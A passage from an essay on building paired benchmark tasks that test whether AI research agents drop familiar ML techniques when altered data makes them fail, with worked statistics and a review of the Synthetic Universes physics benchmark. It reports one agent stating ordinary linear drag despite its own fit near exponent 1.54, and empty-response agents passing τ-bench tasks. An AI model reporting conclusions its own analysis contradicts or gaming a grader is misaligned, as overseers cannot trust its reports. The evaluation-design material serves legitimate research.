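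They can remove most of the disturbance by grouping images by class within each normalization batch while mixing classes within each update. For example, the network could process 16 batches of 16 images, each batch from one class, and average the gradients before changing any weights. Without batch normalization, the average gradient is the same however the 256 images are grouped, so the control should give almost the same result in both versions. The control is still worth running because a data loading mistake could easily make the results differ.

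Published failures suggest that the design would work. Wu and Johnson describe an object detector whose second stage classifies many candidate regions from each image. With one image per GPU, each normalization batch contained regions from only that image, and the detector's average precision was 30.7 (higher is better), compared with 41.1 when that stage had no normalization. Shuffling the regions between GPUs raised the score to 41.7. Grouping the regions by image thus turned normalization's 0.6-point gain into a 10.4-point loss. However, a gain of only 0.6 points would make for a weak standard version of the task.

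A mismatch between the averages used in training and at test time can hurt a detector even when the batches cause no problems. A second detector in the same paper applies one set of layers to five versions of an image's features, each at a different scale. It scored 34.1 with separate averages for each scale in training but shared averages at test time, 39.1 with separate averages in both, and 38.7 without normalization.

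Training across several machines that each hold part of the data produces the same problem. *Machine Learning Systems for Highly-Distributed and Rapidly-Growing Data* (2019) reports that batch means differed between machines by 6% to 51% when each machine held different kinds of examples, and by 1% to 5% when the data was evenly mixed. Batch normalization lost accuracy in the uneven case even when machines combined their updates at every step. Group normalization is again a good reference solution. In *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019), it reached 79.2% accuracy on unevenly divided data, as good as on evenly mixed data.

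In this setting, designers can also hide the alteration in the data files. The training code can read one normalization batch from each of 16 files. Each file holds a random mixture of classes in the standard version and a single class in the altered version, so the code is identical in both. An agent might discover the grouping and reshuffle the data, which would make batch normalization work again. That would be excellent research, so designers should either count it as a success or make the files read-only and say so in both versions.

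An agent could recall this exception too. Ioffe and Szegedy's original paper says the mean and variance are stable provided that every batch comes from the same distribution, and reports that more thorough shuffling raised validation accuracy by about 1%. *Batchless Normalization* (2022) lists the dependence between examples in a batch as a drawback and calls it "cheating". But the agent would first have to notice that its batches are grouped, which neither the instructions nor the code would reveal.

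### Breaking it through the signal

Layer normalization normalizes each example separately, so rearranging the batches doesn't affect it. But it can fail if it removes the information that determines the label.

Layer normalization turns the input (1, 2, 3), which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Doubling the input to (2, 4, 6) also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Ba and colleagues prove in general that rescaling a single example doesn't change the prediction of a layer-normalized network.

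In the altered task, the label depends only on the input's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Half the inputs have length 1 and form one class, and the other half have length 2 and form the other. Their directions follow the same distribution in both classes. If the network applies layer normalization first, later layers receive the same distribution of inputs from both classes, so accuracy falls to 50% and more training can't raise it.

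The matched standard version can use the same kind of input but make the label depend only on the input's direction. The input's length varies widely, and layer normalization should help by removing this irrelevant variation.

An accuracy of exactly 50% looks like a bug, however, so designers can make the failure less severe by basing the label on direction for 70% of inputs and on length for the other 30%. The best possible classifier after a layer normalization would then score 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%, while one with access to the length could reach 100%. Designers can adjust this gap by changing the 30% share.

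#### How the length gets back in

The argument fails if the network adds a bias before the normalization. A bias is a learned constant, and most software adds one to every linear layer by default. Suppose the linear layer only adds the bias (1, 0, 0) to its input. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) become (2, 2, 3) and (3, 4, 6). After layer normalization they are roughly (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41) and (−1.07, −0.27, 1.34), which a later layer can easily separate. The bias stays the same size while the rest of the signal doubles, so the proportions between the features depend on the input's length.

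Ba and colleagues' proof holds because their formula adds the bias after the normalization. A designer who relied on the proof but used a standard linear layer, which adds its bias before the normalization, could build an altered task in which layer normalization still works. An agent that kept layer normalization in that task would be right but would be scored as stubborn.

Leaving out the first bias wouldn't look suspicious, since many networks with batch normalization do so. Ioffe and Szegedy explain that a bias before batch normalization has no effect because subtracting the batch mean cancels it. In layer normalization, the subtraction cancels only the part of the bias that all features share. Starter code for the altered task could therefore begin with a linear layer without a bias, followed directly by a slot for normalization. The standard version of the task must have the same starter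 code.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, also carries the original length around the normalization. The constant *ε* lets some of the length through when the inputs are tiny. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) derives how quickly this effect fades for RMSNorm as the inputs grow. With *ε* = 0.00001 and entries of typical size 0.001, the normalized entries are typically about 0.30, and doubling the input raises this to 0.53. With entries of typical size 1, doubling the input changes the output by only about four parts in a million.

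Something similar seems to have happened unintentionally in StyleGAN, an image-generating network whose pictures often contained blobs that looked like water droplets. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) proposes that the generator was producing one very strong spike that dominated the averages, which let it control the strength of the signal everywhere else. The blobs disappeared when the researchers removed the normalization step, which supports this explanation. If training can produce such a workaround on its own, the only safe course is to train the network with and without the layer and measure the difference.

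Even when the length is gone, the layer may still be worth having. Tao and colleagues studied QK-normalization, which removes most of the length information from the vectors that determine which earlier words a language model attends to. In a 190-million-parameter model without it, swapping the lengths of some of these vectors between words raised the loss by 0.188, so the model was clearly using the lengths. With QK-normalization, the same swap raised the loss by only 0.00012. Yet this model had the better validation loss, 4.10 against 4.19, presumably because steadier training outweighed the lost information. At 7 billion parameters the two losses were almost equal, at 2.90 and 2.89.

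The simplest reference solution is a small network with no normalization. Batch normalization should also work if the batches are mixed, because it normalizes across examples and so preserves their differences in length. This task therefore pairs well with the two-example task, where the solution is to stop averaging across examples. An agent that has only memorised the advice to replace batch normalization with a per-example method would pass the two-example task but fail this one.

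The exception is old and easy to find. Ioffe and Szegedy warned in 2015 that normalizing within a single example discards the absolute scale of its signals. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, presents this as an advantage because it keeps training from diverging. *Instance Normalization* (2016) introduced a layer that normalizes each feature of each image separately, in order to discard contrast so that a network could repaint photographs in the style of an artwork.

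An agent may be less likely to connect this knowledge with a task that never mentions length. For example, it might have to estimate from photographs how thick the fog was. Fog lowers contrast, so normalizing each image first would remove much of the evidence. Other clues would remain, such as how far away objects are still visible, so the harm would be only partial and the designers would have to measure it.

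## Making a data augmentation fail

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples. A program might mirror a photograph of a dog, shift its colours or cut out part of it, and keep the label "dog". The network gets more variety from the same photographs and usually does better on new ones. This only works if the label is still correct after the alteration.

*3DRot* (2025) describes horizontal flipping as the most widely used geometric augmentation for colour images, because it preserves labels and adds little overhead. Practitioners don't always check whether an augmentation suits their data. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) notes that practitioners commonly adopt AutoAugment, a ready-made set of augmentations, "as is".

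### When a flip changes the label

Suppose the task is to tell left gloves from right gloves, with equal numbers of each. As with left-turn and right-turn signs, a flipped glove looks like the opposite class but keeps its old label. If the training code flips each picture with probability *q*, the pictures that look like left gloves are a mixture of unflipped left gloves, in proportion 1 − *q*, and flipped right gloves, in proportion *q*. The probability that a left-looking picture has the label "left" is therefore

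(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) + *q*) = 1 − *q*.

At the usual setting of *q* = 0.5, this is 50%. The picture then gives no information about the label, and accuracy on new, unflipped pictures falls to 50% no matter how long the network trains.

With *q* = 0.2, four out of five left-looking pictures still have the label "left". "Left" remains the best guess, so accuracy could in principle stay high, though in practice it would drop somewhat because a fifth of the labels are wrong. Confidence above 80%, however, is no longer justified. An agent can therefore remove much of the harm by flipping less often. Designers need to decide beforehand how to score this, and it should probably count as a partial response, since the agent has made a change that its results supported.

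A similar failure has occurred in practice. Van Brunt, Kay and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Fish with Temporal Representations of Sonar Video*, trained a network to count salmon swimming upstream and downstream in an Alaskan river. When they added horizontal flips, the counting error rose from 43.2% to 111.5% with 481 hand-labelled training images, and from 49.2% to 53.6% with about 33,000 automatically labelled ones. They explain that flipping misrepresented how many fish swim each way, and that fish swimming with the current move differently from fish swimming against it. The validation set held only 183 fish, 175 of them going upstream, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the error rose with both training sets.

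Van Brunt and colleagues then corrected the flip. Their images have a channel that records each fish's sideways position, and inverting it when flipping an image restored the original direction of travel. The error fell to 39.3% and 44.3%, lower than with no horizontal flips.

An even simpler repair for the glove task is to swap the label whenever the code flips the picture. Every flipped left glove then becomes a correctly labelled right glove, which gives the agent useful extra data. As with a repaired batch normalization layer, designers shouldn't count this as persistence. The basic reference solution is to train without flips.

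#### Clues that give the flip away

The 50% figure holds only if nothing in a picture reveals whether it is flipped. If a shop sign is visible behind the glove, the sign's writing is backward in a flipped picture. The network can learn to answer with the hand the glove appears to fit when the writing is normal, and with the other hand when the writing is backward. It would then do well despite the flips, and an agent would be right to keep them.

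Clues that a photograph has been mirrored are common. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to distinguish Instagram photographs from their mirror images, and the networks got 80% right. With photographs containing text excluded, they still got 74%, using clues such as watches, phones and shirt collars. An earlier version reached 92%, partly by detecting traces that JPEG compression leaves near the edges of an image. A camera can also leave such traces when it reconstructs colours.

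How much a clue helps will vary. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave a robot the task of pushing one block to the left and another to the right. Their network was designed to treat mirrored scenes as mirror images, so without a clue it can't tell left from right and can succeed at most half the time. When the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, this network succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network.

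The safest course is to render the gloves by computer on plain backgrounds and save the images without lossy compression. If designers instead photographed only right gloves and flipped the files to make the left ones, backward writing or compression traces could identify the class, and the network could solve the task without using the gloves.

### Setting the dose

To keep accuracy from falling to a suspicious 50%, designers can mix gloves with ordinary objects. Let *s* be the share of examples, in both training and test data, that belong to mirror-image classes. Suppose accuracy without flips is 90% on every class, flips add 2 points on the ordinary classes, and accuracy on the mirror-image classes drops from 90% to 50%. The net effect of flipping on average accuracy is

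(1 − *s*)(0.02) − *s*(0.40) = 0.02 − 0.42*s*.

This is zero when *s* = 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. Below that share flipping helps, at it flipping is useless, and above it flipping harms. In a dataset with 100 classes of equal size, each pair of mirror-image classes adds 2% to *s*:

| Mirror-image pairs | Share *s* | Accuracy without flips | Accuracy with flips | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
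| 0 | 0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | +2.0 |
| 1 | 2% | 90.0% | 91.2% | +1.2 |
| 2 | 4% | 90.0% | 90.3% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 6% | 90.0% | 89.5% | −0.5 |
| 6 | 12% | 90.0% | 87.0% | −3.0 |
| 12 | 24% | 90.0% | 81.9% | −8.1 |

Designers could make flipping almost useless by using three pairs and giving each of those six classes about four-fifths as many images as each of the other classes.

Six pairs would be a good default. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, three runs per condition are enough to detect a three-point loss, but not to reliably detect the effect of two or three pairs, so an agent that keeps the flips with so few pairs hasn't made a mistake. An agent that relied entirely on memory would behave much the same regardless of the number of pairs.

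All versions of the task can share the same code, instructions and even images, and differ only in the label file. Suppose the dataset includes several designs of glove, and each design comes in left and right forms with either a short or a long cuff. In the standard version, the two classes for each design are short-cuffed and long-cuffed, so flipping an image preserves its label. In the altered version, the classes are left and right, so flipping makes the label wrong. Task designers can control how much of the dataset this affects by choosing which glove designs to relabel. Both distinctions should be about equally easy to learn without flips.

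There is some evidence that changing only the label can remove the benefit of flipping. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) found that flips helped a network judge the quality of heart scans but did not help it outline the regions of the heart in the same dataset. The paper tentatively attributes this to flipped hearts being anatomically wrong, which matters more for outlining.

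The 2-point gain and 40-point loss are assumptions that designers should replace with measurements. Wang and colleagues tested a network built to ignore rotations and reflections on printed digits, where an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. If the two look exactly alike, theory limits such a network to an average accuracy of 50% on them. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on 6 and from 96.1% to 76.2% on 9, while no other digit's accuracy fell by as much as half a point. They suspect that the network exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. A glove task with imperfect mirror images would need a larger share of gloves for the augmentation to do the same harm.

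Augmentation can also introduce a small share of contradictory examples by accident. In *SIGMA*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to mark which part of a picture an editing program had changed, given the editing instruction. Their training code flipped half the pictures but left the instructions alone, so "remove the cup on the left" could be paired with a picture whose cup was on the right. Such instructions made up 5.7% of the data, so in about 2.9% of training samples the instruction could contradict the picture. Retraining without flips on samples with such instructions raised the average F1 score from 77.35 to 78.66 on one test set and from 72.05 to 72.62 on another. The comparison shows that a few per cent of contradictory examples can measurably lower performance, but not whether flipping was harmful overall, because the corrected version still flipped everything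 else.

Flips can also be nearly harmless where one might expect them to hurt. In *MOO* (2026), removing them made almost no difference to networks trained on views of one side to identify individual cows, even though cows have asymmetric coats.

### How visible the cause is

With six pairs, adding flips lowers average accuracy by three points. An agent that watches only the average has enough reason to drop the flips, but it can't tell why accuracy fell. It could reasonably suspect that the network needs longer training, since augmentation makes the training data harder to fit. If it spends its next few runs testing that, it will look persistent.

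An agent that checks accuracy class by class will find the problem quickly. Eighty-eight classes have improved to 92%, twelve have dropped to 50%, and nearly all the new errors are left gloves classified as right gloves or the reverse. The problem can be summarized by the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes, which grows from 0 to 42 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) compares this gap with and without augmentation.

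With only two pairs, the average is misleading, because flipping everything raises it by 0.3 points even though accuracy on four classes is 50%. An agent that flips only the other 96 classes should reach an average of about 91.9% instead of 90.3%, assuming those flips don't affect the gloves. This version is a good test of diagnosis but a poor test of persistence, because flipping never lowers the average. If designers want flipping to lower the score however few pairs there are, they can score the agent on its worst class instead, but they would then have to do the same in the standard version.

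Some agents check more than overall accuracy. A research log in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) shows an AI system planning to fix "label-dependent augmentation issues" and recording accuracy on the worst group alongside overall accuracy. But the system was studying misleading correlations in image data, so it had an obvious reason to look at groups. It may not check them when the task is just to raise accuracy.

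A more sophisticated check could mislead an agent. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, train a classifier to tell original data from randomly transformed data. If its accuracy can't beat 50%, the transformed examples look just like the originals. With equal numbers of left and right gloves, flipping swaps the two halves of the dataset, so the classifier can't detect the flips and they seem safe. Lin and colleagues make the same point about hands, noting that each hand differs from its mirror image but a collection of both kinds looks the same when mirrored. The check misses the problem because it ignores the labels. Lawrence and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which compares how well orientation alone predicts the label before and after random transformations.

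Designers can adjust how easy the problem is to notice. Class names such as "left glove" would let an agent foresee it before running anything, so the classes should be numbered instead. Some agents can also look at the images, and they would recognise a glove more easily than a computer-generated shape with no everyday name. The evaluation script can print accuracy for every class or only the average, as long as it does the same in both versions of the task.

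### Colour changes and crops

Random colour changes normally help, especially in contrastive learning, where a network learns from unlabelled images by giving altered copies of one image similar internal descriptions. Without the colour changes, the descriptions are significantly worse, according to *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020). But changing the colours discards information that some tasks need. *Feature Dropout* (2022) gives as examples identifying bird species, which can depend on colour, and telling the time of day, which depends on brightness.

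In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this kind of loss with rotation. Adding random rotations to training cut a network's accuracy at identifying a picture's orientation from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy at recognising objects fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. An agent that measured only object recognition would have missed most of the loss.

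For random hue shifts to fail, colour has to determine the label. Suppose two classes of car differ only in hue, by *d* degrees on the colour wheel, and training shifts every hue by a random amount of up to *h* degrees either way. If *d* is greater than *h*, no shifted car from one class reaches the original hue of the other, so the network can still classify unaltered pictures correctly. If *d* is less than *h*, both classes produce each original hue equally often, so the network can only guess. With shifts of up to 36 degrees, the network can't tell red cars from orange ones 30 degrees away, but it can tell them from yellow ones 60 degrees away. Real cars vary in hue, which would make the threshold less sharp. An agent can also fix the problem by making the shifts smaller, which is hard to distinguish from routine tuning, whereas flipping gives the agent a clearer choice.

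Random crops can remove the detail that decides the label. If a crop keeps half the width and half the height, a small mark in the centre of the picture always survives. A mark near a corner, a tenth of the way in from both edges, survives only 4% of the time (20% in each direction). But a crop without the mark does less harm than a flipped glove, because it removes evidence for the label rather than giving false evidence. The network can still learn from the crops that contain the mark, and the full test picture always shows it. The harm therefore depends on how much training the network gets, and designers can't calculate it in advance.

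The best-known evidence that augmentation can harm some classes while helping on average comes from cropping. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. As they allowed smaller crops, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Some classes remained recognisable with only 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise with about 50% of it. For 4.5% of classes, they could reject, at 95% confidence, the hypothesis that cropping helped ResNet-50. With a newer network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, they could do so for only 0.1% of classes.

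They found that even weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and doesn't alter the images, has uneven effects across classes. A drop in accuracy on one class therefore doesn't prove that an augmentation has made that class's labels false. Later studies report the same pattern for other augmentations. Angelakis and Rass, in *The Specifics Of Data Affect Augmentation-Induced Bias*, report that adding random flips contributes to it, and *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) covers methods such as mixup.

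Much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels. Many of its photographs fit several classes, but the original labels allow only one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the predictions with labels that accept every plausible answer. The average drop on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping. But some of the harm was real, because a tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel, and the network then learns to predict "car" for a wheel.

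This makes crops hard to repair. When Kirichenko and colleagues tried the obvious fix of not cropping the classes that lost accuracy, accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes fell further, from 53.9% to 43.0%. Improving accuracy on wheels requires changing how the code crops cars. Weakening the crops for 50 classes that the network had begun to predict too often raised accuracy on the affected classes to 56.3% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. In an altered task based on crops, an agent could thus respond sensibly to its results, get a worse score and go back to cropping everything. Scoring the agent by a simple count of persistence would wrongly penalize it for going back.

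## Checking the variant before any agent runs

The calculations for batches, gloves and hues show how a technique should fail, but a forgotten bias term or a shop sign in the background can still make it work. An agent that kept using the technique would then be marked down for a correct choice. Before testing any agent, designers should put both versions of the task through six checks, most of which need only ordinary training runs.

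### Confirm the help and the harm

The first check is to train the network with and without the technique in both the standard and altered versions of the task, which makes four groups of runs. The technique should raise accuracy in the standard version and lower it in the altered one, and both differences should be larger than chance would explain.

The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

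*n* = 2*σ*²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation between identical runs and Δ is the smallest loss worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real loss of that size at 80%. If runs vary by 0.5 points and the loss is 1 point, *n* is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 = 3.9, or four runs per group.

This formula uses the normal approximation, which assumes that the designers know *σ* exactly. In practice they estimate it from the same few runs, and a t-test accounts for that uncertainty. With four runs per group, a t-test detects the one-point loss only about 65% of the time. Five runs per group raise this to 79% and six to 88%.

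| Loss to detect | Runs per group, normal approximation | Runs per group, t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 3 |
| 1 point | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 17 |
| 0.25 points | 63 | 64 |

The task has to pass two tests, one showing that the technique helps and one showing that it harms. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding, both succeed only 64% of the time, so it is better to aim for 90% each. For one-point effects, reaching 90% takes seven runs in each of the four groups, or 28 in total.

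All these numbers depend on the half-point guess for *σ*, which could be badly wrong. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed 1,000 copies of one small image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.36 points, and the worst copy was 8 points below the median. For language models trained with one recipe on three tasks, the standard deviations were 0.2, 0.5 and 6.1 points. Detecting a one-point loss takes about 30 runs per group when *σ* is 1.36 points and more than 580 when it is 6.1, in which case the designers should find another task.

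A pilot study gives a better estimate of *σ*, but recommendations for the size of the pilot vary. Knopov and Shvai suggest four to six runs per method, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives ten seeds as an example, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) recommends at least 20. Small pilots tend to underestimate *σ*. When Knopov and Shvai drew pilots of five runs per method from their 1,000 classifiers, two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small. Experiments planned for an 80% chance of success succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time.

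They fixed this by planning with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for the variance, which brought the success rate back to 78% to 80%. For two groups of five pilot runs, this multiplies the variance estimate by 1.74. A measured *σ* of 0.5 becomes 0.66, and the t-test for a one-point loss needs eight runs per group instead of six.

With few runs, a comparison can also show a convincing difference where there is none. Colas and colleagues compared a reinforcement learning algorithm with an identical copy of itself, using five seeds for each, and got a p-value of 0.031, which most papers would report as significant.

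Each group's learning rate should also be tuned with the same effort. Networks with batch normalization tolerate higher learning rates, so a rate that suits one group could create the harm or hide it. The check should compare the best results that an agent could reach with and without the technique.

### Find a method that works

An altered task needs a reference solution, because an agent may reasonably go back to the familiar technique if no better method exists. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend supplying an automatic solver, a program that completes the task from start to finish. For an altered task, the solver should work from the files the agent is given, stay within the agent's budget, and clearly beat the best result with the technique.

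Without a check that a task can be solved, an evaluation can count failures on impossible tasks against the model. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested language models on a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. The original experiments had counted failures on such puzzles against the models. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved even 100 pairs with a boat for four.

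*The Illusion of Thinking* now includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and replies that most models already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes just 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that their model struggled most with four and five pairs and a three-person boat. Some of the failures were therefore real, but the original scores could not show how many.

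Designers should also submit the starter code unchanged and confirm that it scores badly. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were impossible, and doing nothing counted as refusing them. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking pilot runs for odd results. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

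### Give the agent enough runs to see it

The designers may need 28 runs to be sure of the harm, but an agent doesn't need that much certainty to change course. Suppose the technique adds *g* points in the standard version and costs *h* points in the altered one. The agent trains one network with the technique and one without, and sees a loss of exactly *h*. That result is

exp((*g* + *h*)² / 4*σ*²)

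times likelier in the altered version than in the standard one. If *g* and *h* are both 1 point and *σ* is 0.5, the factor is about 55. An agent that was 95% confident in the technique should drop to 26% after this single pair of runs. If *g* and *h* are only half a point each, the factor is 2.7, and it takes three such pairs to bring the agent down to 49%.

Real agents need more runs than this because they don't know *σ* in advance and a single pair of runs can mislead. A sensible minimum budget lets the agent repeat the decisive comparison several times and still have runs left to try alternatives.

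The budget is easier to judge in training runs than in hours. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave agents 24 hours of computing to improve a small language model. Each trial took five minutes, so an agent got through about 300. At that rate, a comparison with six runs on each side would take an hour. If each run took two hours, the same comparison would take all 24 hours.

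Agents also use the same budget very differently, so a budget that suits one agent can leave another with little evidence. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, report on tests at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In one, agents mixed 40 simulated ingredients to make a better material. The measurements were noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments and GPT-5.4 about 35. Many runs failed because the agent wrote a search program too large for its time or memory limit.

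Rowstron and Chadha scored the final material without noise, so the agent gained nothing from a lucky measurement. Designers of an altered machine learning task can similarly reduce the effect of luck by retraining the agent's final method with several fresh seeds and averaging the results.

### Synthetic Universes

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) describes Synthetic Universes, a physics benchmark that was built to answer almost the same question and has instructive problems. It pairs simulated worlds that follow familiar laws with nearby twins that follow altered ones. For example, gravitational force falls with the square of the distance in the familiar world and with the distance raised to the power 2.3 in its twin. The agent, Claude Code with Python tools, gets a table of observations and has to report the law. The variable names are neutral, and the instructions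 don't mention gravity or identify the world.

Chauhan grades each law in two ways. The first tests prediction. The grading program runs the law on a later stretch of the same motion and on motion from a new starting point, and the error must stay within a fixed limit. The second compares the law itself with the one that generated the data.

The plan was for 60 runs, covering six families of worlds, five random seeds, and a familiar and an altered version of each. The paper reports on the first 23. One crashed, two were in familiar worlds and passed both tests, and 20 were in altered worlds:

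| Family | Familiar law | Altered law | Passed on prediction | Recovered the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force proportional to stretch | Stretch to the power 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Distance to the power −2 | Distance to the power −2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force proportional to speed | Speed to the power 1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Ordinary pendulum | Extra pull at wide angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
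| Conservation | Under audit | Under audit | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Coupling | Under audit | Under audit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only two of the 20 answers passed both tests. Six predicted well with the wrong law, three had the right law but predicted badly, seven failed both tests, and the grading program couldn't read the other two.

One drag run looks a lot like persistence. The agent's analysis put the exponent at about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. Linear drag still passed on prediction, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084 against a limit of 0.10, so the test data gave the agent little reason to change its answer. In the gravity task, a correct law failed on prediction, possibly because small errors in it build up over several orbits.

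*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found the same difference between fitting the data and recovering the law, using other models and real data. GPT-5.5 fitted the Keeling curve, a long record of carbon dioxide in the air, better than the strongest published baseline but recovered only the trend in the hidden law. On a problem about how glass bends different colours of light, it recovered the full law but fitted the data worse than the baseline.

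A good final accuracy doesn't show that the agent found out why the technique failed. It may not even show that the agent dropped the technique, unless the designers have checked that keeping it lowers the score.

#### Can the data separate the two laws?

An agent can't be blamed for missing the altered law if the data fit both laws equally well. Chauhan therefore planned to have an ordinary fitting program try both on every dataset. The altered family of laws includes the familiar one as a special case, because its exponent can take any value, including 2. It will always fit at least as well, so a fair comparison has to charge it for the extra freedom. The test does this with the Bayesian information criterion,

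BIC = *N* ln(*E*) + *k* ln(*N*),

where *N* is the number of observations, *E* the average squared error and *k* the number of fitted parameters. (The full version adds a tiny constant to *E*.) The family with the lower BIC wins. With 200 observations, one extra parameter costs ln(200) = 5.3, so the altered family has to cut the squared error by at least 2.6%. The fitted law must then also pass the same prediction tests as the agent's.

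Passing this test would show only that the data are sufficient for a program that already knows which laws to consider, while the agent has to think of the altered law on its own. The corrected version of the test wasn't finished when the paper came out, so Chauhan reports no results from it, and some of the spring failures might be due to uninformative data.

#### More evidence for the same law

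The second planned control, the Evidence Ladder, keeps the hidden law fixed and gives agents data at four levels of strength. For gravity, the stronger levels cover a longer stretch of the orbit with about the same number of observations. Under the familiar law, the orbit's closest point stays in the same place. With an exponent of 2.3, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about 70 degrees each orbit. This shift is hard to miss over several orbits but can't be seen in a short arc.

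The spring data cover a wider range of swing sizes. An ordinary spring has the same period for small and large swings, but with an exponent of 1.3, doubling the swing shortens the period by about 10%. An agent that sees only one swing size would miss this.

With five seeds for each level and family, the ladder needs 40 runs. If agents weigh evidence against what they remember, they should recover the law more often at the higher levels. A flat trend would be evidence against this. These runs were also unfinished, so there is no trend to report, but the design is worth copying. In a glove task, designers could keep the labels the same and vary how many training runs the agent is allowed.

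#### The family that had to go

In the conservation worlds, agents had to find a quantity that stays constant when objects interact. Separate agents kept finding the same energy-like quantity, the product of one variable and the square of another, which stayed constant to within numerical precision. Chauhan hadn't intended the worlds to have this quantity, and it undermined the contrast between the familiar and altered worlds, so the conservation family no longer counts as evidence about prior knowledge. The coupling family is also on hold because only one run finished, which is too few to check it.

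Before designers bring back the conservation family, they must run a new test to confirm that a library of simple candidate formulas fails on fresh data from its generator. For images, they can run a similar test by training a trivial classifier on file size, average brightness or border colour. If the classifier can tell left gloves from right ones, the task contains a regularity that they didn't intend.

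Chauhan concludes only that predicting well and finding the right law are different achievements and need separate tests. Only two familiar worlds were finished, so the paper doesn't claim to measure how much a misleading prior hurts. It also doesn't claim that stronger evidence makes agents give up familiar laws, or that the failures come from a language model's training, since no method without such training attempted the same worlds.

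### Match the difficulty

A good fourth check is to run a search method that has no knowledge of the literature, a baseline missing from Synthetic Universes. If that method also does worse on the altered version, the altered version is harder, and part of any drop in an agent's score has nothing to do with memory.

Random search is the simplest choice. The designers list options such as normalization type, learning rate and network depth, and a program picks combinations at random. Suppose that 5% of combinations reach the target score in the standard version and 2% in the altered one. Random search then needs an average of 20 trials in the standard version and 50 in the altered one. For a 90% chance of success, it needs 45 trials in the standard version and 114 in the altered one. With 500 random combinations in each version, a gap this large would be about 2.6 standard errors, so it would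 be unlikely to arise by chance.

The designers should first compare the two versions with the technique fixed at its right setting, which is on in the standard version and off in the altered one. This shows whether everything else is equally hard. Then they should repeat the comparison with the full menu of options, because the number of right answers also affects difficulty. If the menu offers batch, layer, group and no normalization, three of the four might work in the standard version and only one in the altered version. Random search would then take three times as long on average in the altered version, even with everything else equal.

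Ferreira and colleagues provide a setup for this. They ran random search and three more sophisticated methods alongside language model agents on their training task. Each had 24 hours, and the 14 settings were extracted automatically from the code. The best conventional method reached a loss of 0.9768, almost the same as the 0.9770 reached by a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that could edit the code freely. Random search reached 0.9873. Conventional search can therefore be a demanding benchmark, though it still relies on some human knowledge because people chose the range for each setting.

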